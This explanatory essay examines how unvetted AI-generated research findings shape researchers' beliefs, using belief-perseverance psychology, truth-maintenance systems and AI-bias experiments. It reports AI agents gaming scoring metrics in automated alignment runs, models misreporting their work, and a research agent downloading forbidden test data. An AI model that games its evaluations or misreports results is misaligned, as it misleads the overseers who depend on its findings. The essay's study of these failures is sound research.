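# Contamination of Human Researchers' Beliefs by Unvetted AI-Generated Findings

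## What is contamination by unvetted AI findings?

When AI systems produce research faster than people can check it, researchers read and use findings that may later turn out to be wrong. Contamination is a lingering influence of such findings on a researcher's judgement, one that the researcher would not endorse and cannot reliably remove. A research team can label, trace and delete the files that contain the findings, but the beliefs people formed while reading them are harder to find and remove.

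Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend and checking whether they do, already provides a small example of the problem. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do part of this work. In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three such automated projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. In each run, four to six agents based on Anthropic's model Claude received a task and a description of how their work would be scored. For about 16 hours they submitted findings, each consisting of a hypothesis and a result, and they could read one another's submissions. A typical run produced a couple of hundred findings, written in dense jargon that grew stranger over time.

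In one run, agents looked for ways to teach a model bundles of artificial concepts without making it incoherent. The human researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The scores had risen steadily, which was consistent with that report. The team also copied an agent's conversation in the middle of the run, asked the copy about its goal, and had a separate model rate how well the agent's stated goal and actual behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. Where the ratings dropped, the team found agents gaming the score, which the researcher had missed.

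The human researcher made the opposite mistake on a much more open-ended task, in which agents gathered evidence for a blog post that AI judges would grade. The agents mostly tried to raise their score, and the researcher dismissed a repeat of the run entirely. But the same check-ins showed that the repeat included some real work. One agent had gone to collect data from a research forum, and others had used outside models to test their claims.

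A reader of the post objected that an agent's answer to a direct question is weak evidence, and that its submissions are a better record of what it did. That seems right, but it weakens the ratings more than the account of what happened, since the team mainly used the ratings to decide where in the logs to look. The gaming in the first run did not spoil its overall quality. A bigger limitation is that Arcadia Impact did not follow the researchers afterwards to test whether either wrong impression shaped anyone's later work. The cases do show how a competent person gets a wrong impression. The team suspects that asking an AI to analyse the logs may not help much, because a researcher with a view of the run will ask it to look for what they already expect.

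### Why checking falls behind

Vetting a finding means checking it well enough to rely on it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. Most evaluation in practice does both, as Arcadia Impact's did. How well each works depends on the kind of task.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. For example, people can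 recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define a bus. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Alignment research requires many judgment calls. Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it causes harm, so researchers study substitutes (honesty tests, weaker models, signals inside the network) and then judge how much they can learn from them about the real system. They also have to combine many such results, which is hard when the results share assumptions. Ten papers that share one mistaken assumption about how models behave are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers, even if the reasoning in each is otherwise sound.

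Developers train agents partly on human approval. Approval tracks correctness when human judges are reliable, but when they are systematically wrong, training rewards work that looks correct to them. The remaining errors are then concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is the paper's central argument, and it does not assume that agents sabotage anything.

Suppose a body of research contains 100 errors, 80 conspicuous and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the conspicuous ones and one in five of the subtle ones. They catch 76 and miss 24. If training then reduces the conspicuous errors to 10 but leaves the subtle ones at 20, reviewers catch 13 and miss 17. Fewer errors get through than before, so a larger share of subtle errors does not by itself make reviewed research worse. But reviewers now catch fewer than half of the errors, down from about three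 quarters, and if the agents produce ten times as much work at the same error rate, 170 errors get through.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect problems. Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share training and data may repeat the same error across many papers. Reviewers with a large volume of work to review will hurry, and some arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

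This argument is a prediction, and the evidence for its central step is still thin. The paper cites cases of models cheating on impossible coding tasks and misreporting their work, but these are fairly blatant, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. There is better evidence that checking is hard even when the errors have not been optimised. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a paper describing the work of their AI research system and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers with the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Four others, who also had the full research record and an AI assistant for searching it, found an average of 3.5. Eight reviewers is a very small sample, and the researchers chose the errors deliberately, so the result is evidence about the difficulty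 of review but provides almost none about optimisation pressure.

Carlsmith offers a more hopeful view, that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted their agents to failures that benchmarks can measure, so that fixes are judged by a test score instead of a fallible reviewer. For all ten failures they studied, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues is weakest for research like this, where results can be measured clearly.

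Even there, people still read a great deal. The agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues had the agents write a short paper on each method before training, to help humans understand it and perhaps verify or develop it. This is sensible, but it means that people may read about a method before anyone has established whether it works.

### Taking a finding back

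An unvetted finding is a result, argument or interpretation from an AI system that no reliable check has yet confirmed. It may well be true. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, use the term "verification debt" for the checking still needed before anyone can rely on a contribution. They argue that an unchecked idea does no harm as long as everyone can see that it is provisional, and that the debt begins when someone builds a later claim or decision on it.

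If a finding fails a belated check, a team can undo the damage only if it knows what else depended on that finding. A provenance record lists which system produced each item and which later items rest on it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes research records of this sort, with tags that distinguish human input, model proposals and work that an agent actually executed, and a list of related claims under each claim. However, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cautions that the recorded steps may not match the steps that actually ran.

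A team that has kept a decent record can attempt a rollback, which means returning a research programme to an earlier state by discarding work that was done after a chosen date or that came from a discredited system. Queen and colleagues had to do this after an audit showed that, in a particular round of work, their system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. They restored the saved state from the end of round five, tightened the restrictions and ran the research again from round six.

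The software could be restored to a saved state, but the people who had read the discarded rounds could not. *The Socratic PAUSE*, by the same two writers (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), describes how, over a long exchange with an AI, a published finding, the researcher's reading of it and the AI's own suggestion can merge into one explanation whose separate origins nobody can recover. The paper presents this as a mechanism to guard against and does not measure how often it happens. If this is at all common, a researcher can keep a complete provenance record and still not know where some of their own view came from.

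### Contamination and its neighbours

Psychologists were already using the term "contamination" before it was applied to AI findings. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) repeats a 1994 definition of mental contamination: "unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that results in unwanted judgments, emotions, or behavior." In the paper's example, Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race influenced her. She cannot tell by introspection, because she is aware of her impression but not of how it formed. Even if she suspected bias, she would not know how much to correct for it.

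A narrower sense is useful for research. Exposure is a person's contact with an unvetted finding, whether by reading it, hearing a colleague summarise it or working from it. Contamination is an influence of that finding on the person's later judgement that they would not endorse and cannot reliably remove. A researcher who reads that a method works, treats this as an open question and runs the experiment has been influenced but not contaminated, because they would endorse that influence. They would be contaminated if they heard that the claim did not hold up, agreed, and still rated the rival method a little too low without knowing why.

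Contamination and ordinary learning can look the same while someone is reading. In both cases, the reader absorbs a plausible result and thinks slightly differently afterwards. If the result holds up when checked, they have learned something, perhaps a little early. If it fails, part of what they absorbed is unwelcome, though maybe not all of it, since a false result can still prompt a good question. So the aim cannot be to erase everything an AI system suggested.

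Unlike deliberate persuasion, contamination does not require an intent to promote a belief. An honest agent can cause it by reporting an honest mistake. This affects how to measure it. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), most studies of AI influence record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person switched sides or accepted a recommendation. They miss people who became surer of what they already thought, became a little less sceptical, or drifted in a direction nobody intended. A test of this kind could therefore fail to detect contamination in a researcher.

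*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) uses the term "epistemic pollution" for plausible but unreliable work that accumulates in the scientific literature, peer review records and AI training data. Pollution in these records can lead to contamination, which affects the reader's beliefs. The made-up disease "bixonimania" illustrates the distinction. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, a team led by Osmanovic Thunström put it into circulation in early 2024 through two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. Several chatbots went on to present the disease as real, and according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), so did human researchers who relied on AI output. The planted reports were pollution, but whether the researchers were contaminated depends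 on what they still believed after learning of the hoax, which the episode did not test.

### Conclusions, framings and priorities

A reader can take away something different from what a finding states. For example, a laboratory might study whether language models lie to the people testing them. Its AI agents deliver 200 findings, and the staff spend a month working with these findings before learning that the agents had gamed the tests. The laboratory then withdraws all 200.

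Some staff will have come to believe a conclusion, such as that method X works. This is the easiest case to correct, because the conclusion is written in a file, a provenance record can list the work that relied on it, and a colleague can tell everyone who read it that it no longer holds.

Others will have come to frame lying as a problem of detection. A framing is the choice of question, categories and options through which a person sees a problem, and it is distinct from a claim about the answer. Someone with this framing will keep comparing lie detectors and may never ask whether different training would produce a model that lies less. A failed experiment does not refute a framing, and the framing may not appear in any single file. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents in later stages of automation to propose new research paradigms and new measures of success, and they warn that a flaw in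 such a measure would carry over into all the research that optimises for it.

Or the staff may have picked up a priority, such as moving money away from direction Y because they believe it is a dead end. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, among the important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A mistaken priority may leave very little trace, because a provenance record can list every experiment that depended on a bad result but not the experiments that were never run because of it.

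Unvetted findings can change researchers' priorities even in mathematics, where tasks are most clearly defined. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours. According to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story, the company had followed a group of mathematicians' advice to publish before people had checked or even understood everything. In the same story, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, expected that some colleagues might end their own projects early because of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London defended the release, arguing that it wastes effort to keep working on a theorem that already has a proof. His argument holds for theorems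 that do have one, but a mathematician who dropped a problem because of one of the three withdrawn manuscripts would have done so for a bad reason, and the withdrawal notice would not by itself restore the lost momentum or bring back a student who had moved to another topic.

The agents in the open-ended Arcadia Impact run were assigned a version of this subject. They were to argue that AI safety researchers have been adopting Claude's opinions by working with it. In both the original run and the repeat, their main evidence was the percentage of code changes to a popular testing tool that were written by Claude. That percentage doesn't show what the researchers had come to believe, or whether any of their beliefs would still need correcting if all of that code were deleted.

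## Why can a belief not be deleted like a file?

Withdrawing a claim is easy when a record shows everything that rests on it. Computer scientists worked out how to keep such a record for machines in the 1970s, but it is fairly clear that people don't have one for their own beliefs.

### A program that can take things back

In 1979 Jon Doyle, a computer scientist, published a program called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside a larger reasoning program, stores the reasons for that program's beliefs, and uses them to track which beliefs currently have support. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) uses the name "reason maintenance" instead, which fits better because the program has no access to what the beliefs mean and never checks whether they are true.

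Each belief is a node, which is "in" if the system holds it and "out" if it does not. A reason, written (I, O, c), requires the system to hold the conclusion c if every node in the list I is in and every node in the list O is out. If both lists are empty, c is a premise, which the system holds unconditionally. The system may hold a node only if a chain of reasons whose conditions are met leads to it without going round in a circle. When someone deletes a reason, the system looks for a new set of beliefs that meets these requirements and differs as little as possible from the old one.

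Suppose the laboratory that studies lying in language models keeps its conclusions in a system like this. An AI agent reports success with probe X, a small program that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Method Y is an older technique that looks for lies by questioning the model. The database contains five linked claims:

| Claim | Reasons on record | After the retraction |
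|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI found that probe X detects deception | Premise | Out |
| 2. Probe X detects deception | Claim 1 | Out |
| 3. Deception leaves a readable trace inside the model | Claim 2; separately, an older experiment by the staff | In |
| 4. Method Y is redundant | Claims 2 and 3 together | Out |
| 5. Drop method Y | Claim 4 | Out |

The staff then discover that the agent gamed its test, so it never found what claim 1 describes. They delete the reason that made claim 1 a premise, and claim 1 goes out because it has no other reason. Claim 2 rested only on claim 1, so it goes out as well. Claim 3 loses one of its two reasons but stays in because the older experiment still supports it. Claim 4 needs both 2 and 3, so it goes out, and so does claim 5. This works even if nobody remembers that the decision about method Y had anything to do with a probe.

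The rule against circles prevents two claims from surviving a retraction only because they support each other. Suppose the staff never ran the older experiment, but someone entered claim 3 as a reason for claim 2, thinking that if deception leaves a trace, a probe should be able to find it. Claims 2 and 3 would then support each other. The system would still drop both after the retraction, since neither would have any support from outside the pair. A person could easily go on finding the pair convincing because they fit together so well.

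The system can also restore beliefs. If the laboratory had recorded that "keep funding method Y" holds whenever claim 4 is out, the system would have removed that belief when claim 4 came in and would restore it automatically when claim 4 went out. People have no such mechanism for a project they have stopped thinking about.

As Doyle points out, a system can remove a belief only if it represents that belief explicitly, because removal means deleting every recorded reason for it. If a researcher concluded from claim 2 that the people behind method Y do sloppy work, but never entered that opinion in the system, retracting the claim will not remove the opinion.

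### Why people keep so few reasons

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep track of the original justification for each belief, and should not try to. Feldman's (1989) review summarises the argument. If rational people had to give up every belief whose original justification they had lost track of, they would have to give up most of what they believe, because people generally cannot remember their justifications. Memorising them all would clutter the mind with information it mostly does not need. Harman therefore proposed a weaker rule, that a person should abandon a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

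Dana, an imaginary researcher at the laboratory, spent a month reading the agents' findings. When the laboratory withdraws them, she gives up claim 1 and also claim 2, because she remembers how they were connected. Six weeks later a colleague asks for money to improve method Y, and Dana feels that it is a bit of a dead end. She no longer knows where she got this impression. Under Harman's rule she may keep it, because she has no view about what her reasons were and so does not believe that they were bad.

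Doyle shows that his notation can express this sort of conservatism. When a belief first comes in, the system gives it an extra reason, which holds as long as nobody has directly challenged that belief. In the five-claim example, the staff have directly challenged only claim 1, so claims 2 to 5 stay in. Harman would still expect people to give up whatever they knew rested on claim 1. Dana gave up claim 2 because she knew it did, but she kept her view of method Y because she had lost track of the connection.

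Feldman objected that people who forget their original justification for a belief often acquire a new one. He could not remember how he had first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he was still justified in believing it, because he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him. He would not have been justified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had no forecast and no reason to trust his memory on the subject. Dana's impression of method Y seems more like the belief about the weather. Hunches about research directions seldom get a clear and early correction, so the lack of one is weak evidence that hers is right.

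Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticized a different step, the inference that a way of revising beliefs must be the rational one if its rival is too hard. A method can be too hard for people and still give better answers, which is a good reason to have a machine do it. Doyle similarly suggests that people might prefer a system that reasons differently from them if they do better by using it. A laboratory's provenance record is a simple system of this kind.

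Another argument, from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, was that keeping track of sources takes a great deal of effort and brings little benefit, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification. That may well be true of ordinary life, but it is much less obviously true of a laboratory that might have to withdraw 200 findings in an afternoon.

Philosophers still disagree about whether it is irrational to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that when a person's evidence deteriorates over time, they should keep the beliefs that their earlier evidence supported. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that once someone has told a person that their evidence was worthless, keeping the belief is irrational even by Harman's standard, because the person now has a positive reason to think their grounds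 were bad. These positions seem compatible, because fading evidence and discredited evidence are different things. Dana's case involves both. Her evidence turned out to be worthless, and her memory of its connection to method Y had faded by the time she needed it. Given what she can remember, she might be reasonable and still hold a view that she would reject if she knew how she had formed it.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

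Harman's picture of human memory drew on experiments in which people kept a belief after the evidence for it had been discredited. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two of the best known. The participants, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, were asked to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters had decided in advance who would be told she had done well and who would be told she had done badly. They then explained in detail to some participants that the scores were random and unrelated to their performance.

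Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) report in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that the participants in this earlier work understood and accepted the explanation, but the false scores still had a large effect on how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers watched the task and overheard the debriefing, and their impressions of the participants persisted too. The observers are in some ways the closer parallel to a research group, where many people hear about a result but never work on it.

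Ross and colleagues compared the standard debriefing with a "process" debriefing, which also described how such impressions can persist. Greenspan and Loftus (2022), reviewing research on debriefing, report that the process version was better at removing the lingering effects, and that most early studies had found standard debriefings unable to correct them completely. A poor score can also hurt, and hurt feelings may last for separate reasons. In a doctoral dissertation, Miketta found that participants who had received negative feedback about themselves still had lower well-being a day or more after the debriefing, and also read more hostility into other people's behaviour. These findings are less informative about how long a dry technical belief would last.

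Anderson and colleagues tested a less emotional belief, about whether taking risks makes a firefighter more successful. They gave Stanford undergraduates two case histories of firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, along with each man's answers to questions about taking risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. In the second of two experiments, the researchers later told two thirds of the students that they had made up both cases and assigned them at random. Before being told, half of these students had written an explanation of why risk-taking should go with success, or with failure.

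All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky answer to five new questions. Among students who never learned that the cases were fake, the estimates of those who had seen opposite patterns differed by about 81 percentage points. The gap was 36 points among students who learned the truth and had written no explanation, and about 68 points among those who had written one before learning the truth.

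There were only ten students in each group, and on one of the other measures the effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant by itself. Students who wrote an explanation kept more of the belief after the debriefing, but the experiment cannot show whether explaining the belief made it harder to dislodge or stronger to begin with, because no group wrote an explanation and then went without the debriefing.

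The students could describe the debriefing accurately, and none said they doubted it. Most felt that the relationship they had studied was real anyway and that the fake cases were irrelevant. One student, who had seen the cases in which risk-takers succeed, warned the researchers that the experiment would not work because nobody could be convinced of the opposite, although other students had just been convinced of it.

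Anderson and colleagues think that a causal explanation becomes independent of the data that prompted it. They give the example of a scientist who works out why early humans might have lived in a certain region and still thinks they probably did after the fossil evidence turns out to be worthless. In their first experiment, students who had offered a general principle, such as that firefighting requires a willingness to take risks, kept more of their belief than students who had only restated the two cases. The second experiment found a similar pattern, but the result was too weak to be much evidence by itself.

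This is a problem for researchers because explaining results is part of their job. Suppose Dana spent a week working out why probe X should succeed. She reasoned that a model that lies has to represent both the truth and the lie, and that this extra activity should be visible. Her reasoning did not rely on the agent's test, so she still has this second reason to believe claim 2 after the test is withdrawn.

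Perhaps nobody should delete a belief like a file. Anderson and colleagues accept that bad data can lead someone to notice a real mechanism or recall good evidence that they had underrated, and it would be silly to throw out a sound argument because of who prompted it. But the students in their study found it about as easy to explain why cautious firefighters succeed as why reckless ones do. If Dana could have explained the probe's failure as easily as its success, her explanation is very little evidence that the probe works.

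### What it takes to correct for an influence

The 1994 article by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke that defined mental contamination also set out what a person needs to undo it. The person has to be aware of the influence, want to correct for it, know which way and roughly how far it pushed them, and have enough control over their own response to adjust it. If any of these is missing, the correction fails or goes wrong.

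Awareness is the hardest of these to gain through effort. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) reviewed research on what people can learn about their own minds and concluded that much of mental functioning stays inaccessible however much people introspect. Like Ms. Green, the law partner, Dana can notice her opinion but not how it formed. Her low opinion of method Y may feel to her like ordinary expert judgement.

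A researcher may also remember an idea but misremember where it came from, which is called source confusion. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, doing each step with or without an AI model, and later had to identify the source of each part. Compared with people who did both steps themselves, those who used AI only for the idea had 65 percent lower odds of correctly identifying where the elaboration came from. The odds were 63 percent lower for those who used AI only for the elaboration. As a hypothetical example, if people working without AI were right four times in five, 65 percent lower odds would mean being right a little under three times in five.

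The participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for elaborations. Remembering who produced an idea when working with an AI is a different task from remembering which report a scientific claim came from. But in much AI-assisted research, too, an agent suggests something and a person develops it, or the reverse. If the laboratory asks Dana to set aside everything she got from the agents, she may keep some of their ideas that she now thinks of as hers and discard some that really were hers.

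Even if she knows that the findings affected her, she still has to want to do something about it. She may have two half-finished papers that depend on probe X, which would make anyone slower to look for problems. Even without a stake in their beliefs, the firefighter students saw no need to correct them because they seemed true.

Correcting for a bias also requires knowing its direction and size. Suppose Dana rates method Y at 4 out of 10 but would have given it 6 if she had never read the findings. If she suspects a bias and adds one point, her rating is still too low. If she adds four, it is too high by as much as it was too low before. She can't tell from her experience that she should add two. Even the direction can be unclear, since the 200 findings may have been favourable to method Y in some places and critical in others, and annoyance at the agents might since have pushed her the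 other way.

Warning people about contaminated information has unpredictable effects. Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies that warned people about biasing information or drew their attention to it. In some studies, greater awareness removed the contamination entirely, while in others people adjusted too little. An email warning a laboratory's staff about withdrawn findings could have either effect, and the laboratory would have trouble telling which.

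Finally, Dana may know exactly what to disregard and still be unable to disregard it. The evidence on this is mixed. Wilson and Dunn describe an experiment in which people learned pairs of words and then practised not thinking about one word of a pair. They later had more trouble recalling that word, even when offered money for correct answers. Suppression can therefore work, at least for words, but words that people have tried to forget can still affect the associations they produce in a later, seemingly unrelated task. In another experiment, people who had to avoid stereotypes while writing about a skinhead wrote less stereotyped passages. Afterwards, however, they recognised words connected with the stereotype faster than a control group did, and they chose to keep a greater distance from a skinhead. Suppression also takes mental effort and can backfire when people have other things on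 their minds, as a researcher reviewing eleven proposals in one morning presumably does.

### How different are files, really?

The comparison so far has overstated how much deleting a file accomplishes. A copy may survive in a backup or on a colleague's laptop, and code that somebody wrote because of the file will keep running. If the laboratory has trained a model on the 200 findings, deleting them does not change the model, which, like Dana, has no separate entry for finding 37 that someone could remove.

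The laboratory can train a new model without the findings, or return to a version saved before the findings existed, as Queen and colleagues did with their research system. It can't do either with Dana, and even if it had a saved copy of her from before she started reading, restoring it would erase everything else she learned that month.

Unlike files, beliefs respond to evidence and argument. Among students in the firefighter study who had written no explanation, learning that the cases were fake removed more than half of the difference between the two groups. A person who learns why a finding failed may also understand the subject better than someone who never saw it.

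A person has no complete record of which of their beliefs depend on which others, and nobody else can compile one, because many of the links were never conscious. A person also has no way to delete a belief. Forgetting comes closest, but Wilson and Dunn point out that it is virtually impossible to show that anyone has completely forgotten something, since this would mean proving that no trace of it exists anywhere in memory. An engineer can search a disk and confirm that a file is gone from it, but even if a belief did vanish without trace, neither the person nor the laboratory could confirm it.

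People can outweigh one reason with another. Doyle's system handles contradictions in a similar way. A companion program leaves the existing reasons in place and adds a new one that defeats an assumption that led to the contradiction. If the new reason went away, the old one would take effect again. Similarly, if a later experiment persuades Dana that probe X does not work, but she forgets the experiment before she forgets her clever explanation, her old belief may come back.

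Outweighing a belief also leads to a different result from deleting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dana started with even odds on whether probe X works, and the agent's report moved her to 4 to 1 in favour. Deletion would put her back at even odds. Suppose instead that the withdrawal has no effect on her, which is the worst case, and she then sees a careful new test whose result is eight times as likely if the probe does not work. Her odds drop to 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance that it works. A colleague who saw the same test but never read the report would go from even odds to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent, which is a third of Dana's estimate.

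After three independent tests like this one, Dana's odds are 1 to 128 and her colleague's are 1 to 512. Both now give the probe less than a 1 percent chance of working, so the leftover influence hardly matters. Repeated testing can correct a belief about probe X because whether a probe detects deception in a given set of examples is a fairly precise question. Whether method Y is a dead end is a much less precise question, and no single experiment settles it. If the laboratory has stopped funding method Y, few people will be producing the evidence that could change Dana's mind.

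## How much influence remains after the AI is withdrawn?

People keep what they learned from an AI system's suggestions after it is switched off. Psychologists have measured how much they keep in a handful of experiments, nearly all with members of the public doing simple tasks in a single sitting. The results conflict on whether a warning helps, but are more encouraging about detailed corrections.

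### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants play a doctor diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells meant illness for half the participants, and a majority of light cells did for the other half. Everyone had to pass a short practice test first. Some participants then saw a label above each sample with a recommendation that was presented as an AI's but was actually scripted. The label was correct for five kinds of sample and always wrong for a sixth, which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light, though anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

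In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples it got wrong, against 0.7 for those who worked alone. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 online participants, also tested what happened once the AI was off. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same task to find out whether a warning helps. In the last of their three new experiments, 243 people were in one of three groups. One group worked with the AI, another did so after reading that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and a control group read the warning but never had the AI. Error rates on the one kind of sample that the AI always got wrong were as follows:

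| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, third | AI without a warning, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI with a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Warning only, alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

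In the second experiment of 2023, people with the AI had an error rate 29 percentage points higher than people working alone. The gap fell to 13 points after the AI was withdrawn, so a little under half of the effect remained. For the unwarned group in 2026, the gap fell from 31 points to 18, so nearly three fifths remained. The third experiment of 2023 had no group that worked alone throughout, but if the 7 percent error rate of the people who started alone is a fair baseline, nearly nine tenths of the effect remained. It is not obvious why so much more remained in that experiment.

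Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, the average was 18 percent and the standard deviation was 31 points, which suggests that many people almost entirely stopped making the AI's mistake while some kept repeating it most of the time.

Contrary to Vicente and Matute's expectation, people who first did the task alone were no better at resisting the AI later. Their error rate rose from 7 percent to 37 percent once the labels appeared, the same as for people who had the AI from the start. An AI can also sway people from an answer they have just given. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them,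 and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

At least some people seem to have learned a wrong rule from the AI, which could explain why their errors persisted after it was turned off. The researchers had included a few samples with equal proportions of dark and light cells, which the official rule doesn't classify and the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 out of five of these samples into the category that the AI had wrongly chosen for similar ones, against 2.2 for people who had never used it. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. People who had relied on the AI's labels may also have needed time to start looking properly again. If that were the only cause, their errors should have fallen steadily over the unaided trials, but the third experiment showed no clear fall.

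In all of these experiments, the experimenters removed the AI without telling participants which of its labels had been wrong. This is more like a laboratory ceasing to use a system than withdrawing particular findings. Still, 58 percent of those who had the AI in the second experiment of 2023 said they had detected mistakes, as did about 81 percent of participants in the third.

The evidence that warnings help is weaker than it first looks. In the last experiment of 2026, the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, and the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups' error rates after the AI was withdrawn (15 percent against 24 percent) was not statistically significant.

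Their other two experiments pointed the same way, which is a better reason to believe the warning works. In one, 198 people read either a general warning or none, and the warned group made fewer errors overall. In the other, 175 students were told that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, that it was right 80 percent of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. After the AI was withdrawn, the error rate was 7 percent in the first group, 13 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third, although with so few students those differences could be due to chance.

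A warning probably helps a bit, but it leaves much of the AI's influence in place. In the last experiment, warned participants followed the AI's mistakes almost as often as unwarned ones while it was on. In the first two, warnings made no detectable difference to how people sorted the ambiguous samples. The students who had been told nothing still made the most errors, even though they estimated that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, fairly close to the true 17 percent. Knowing how often a source is wrong does not help much if you have stopped checking which answers are wrong.

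### Why a warning failed for opinions

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People with a biased AI writing assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

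Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

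On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30 percent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions also shifted.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance so that the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with AI suggestions favouring one side moved towards that side, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately after, but neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.

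Accounts of the warning differ a little. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026) compares it to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* (2026), Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. If the warning was fairly vague, it is less surprising that it failed.

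Warnings seemed to help with tissue samples but not with opinions, most likely because the tasks differ. A tissue sample has a right answer that is visible on the screen, and the practice trials had already taught participants how to find it, so a person who has been warned can look again. Someone deciding whether the death penalty should be legal has nothing comparable to look at. In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, the first task is crisp and the second is fuzzy.

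The difference in awareness probably has the same cause. In the last two tissue experiments of 2026, over 80 percent of the people who used the AI said they had found errors in its recommendations, even in the groups that received no warning. About three quarters of the people who wrote essays with the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. A warning prompts people to look for a problem, and in the essays there may have been no obvious one.

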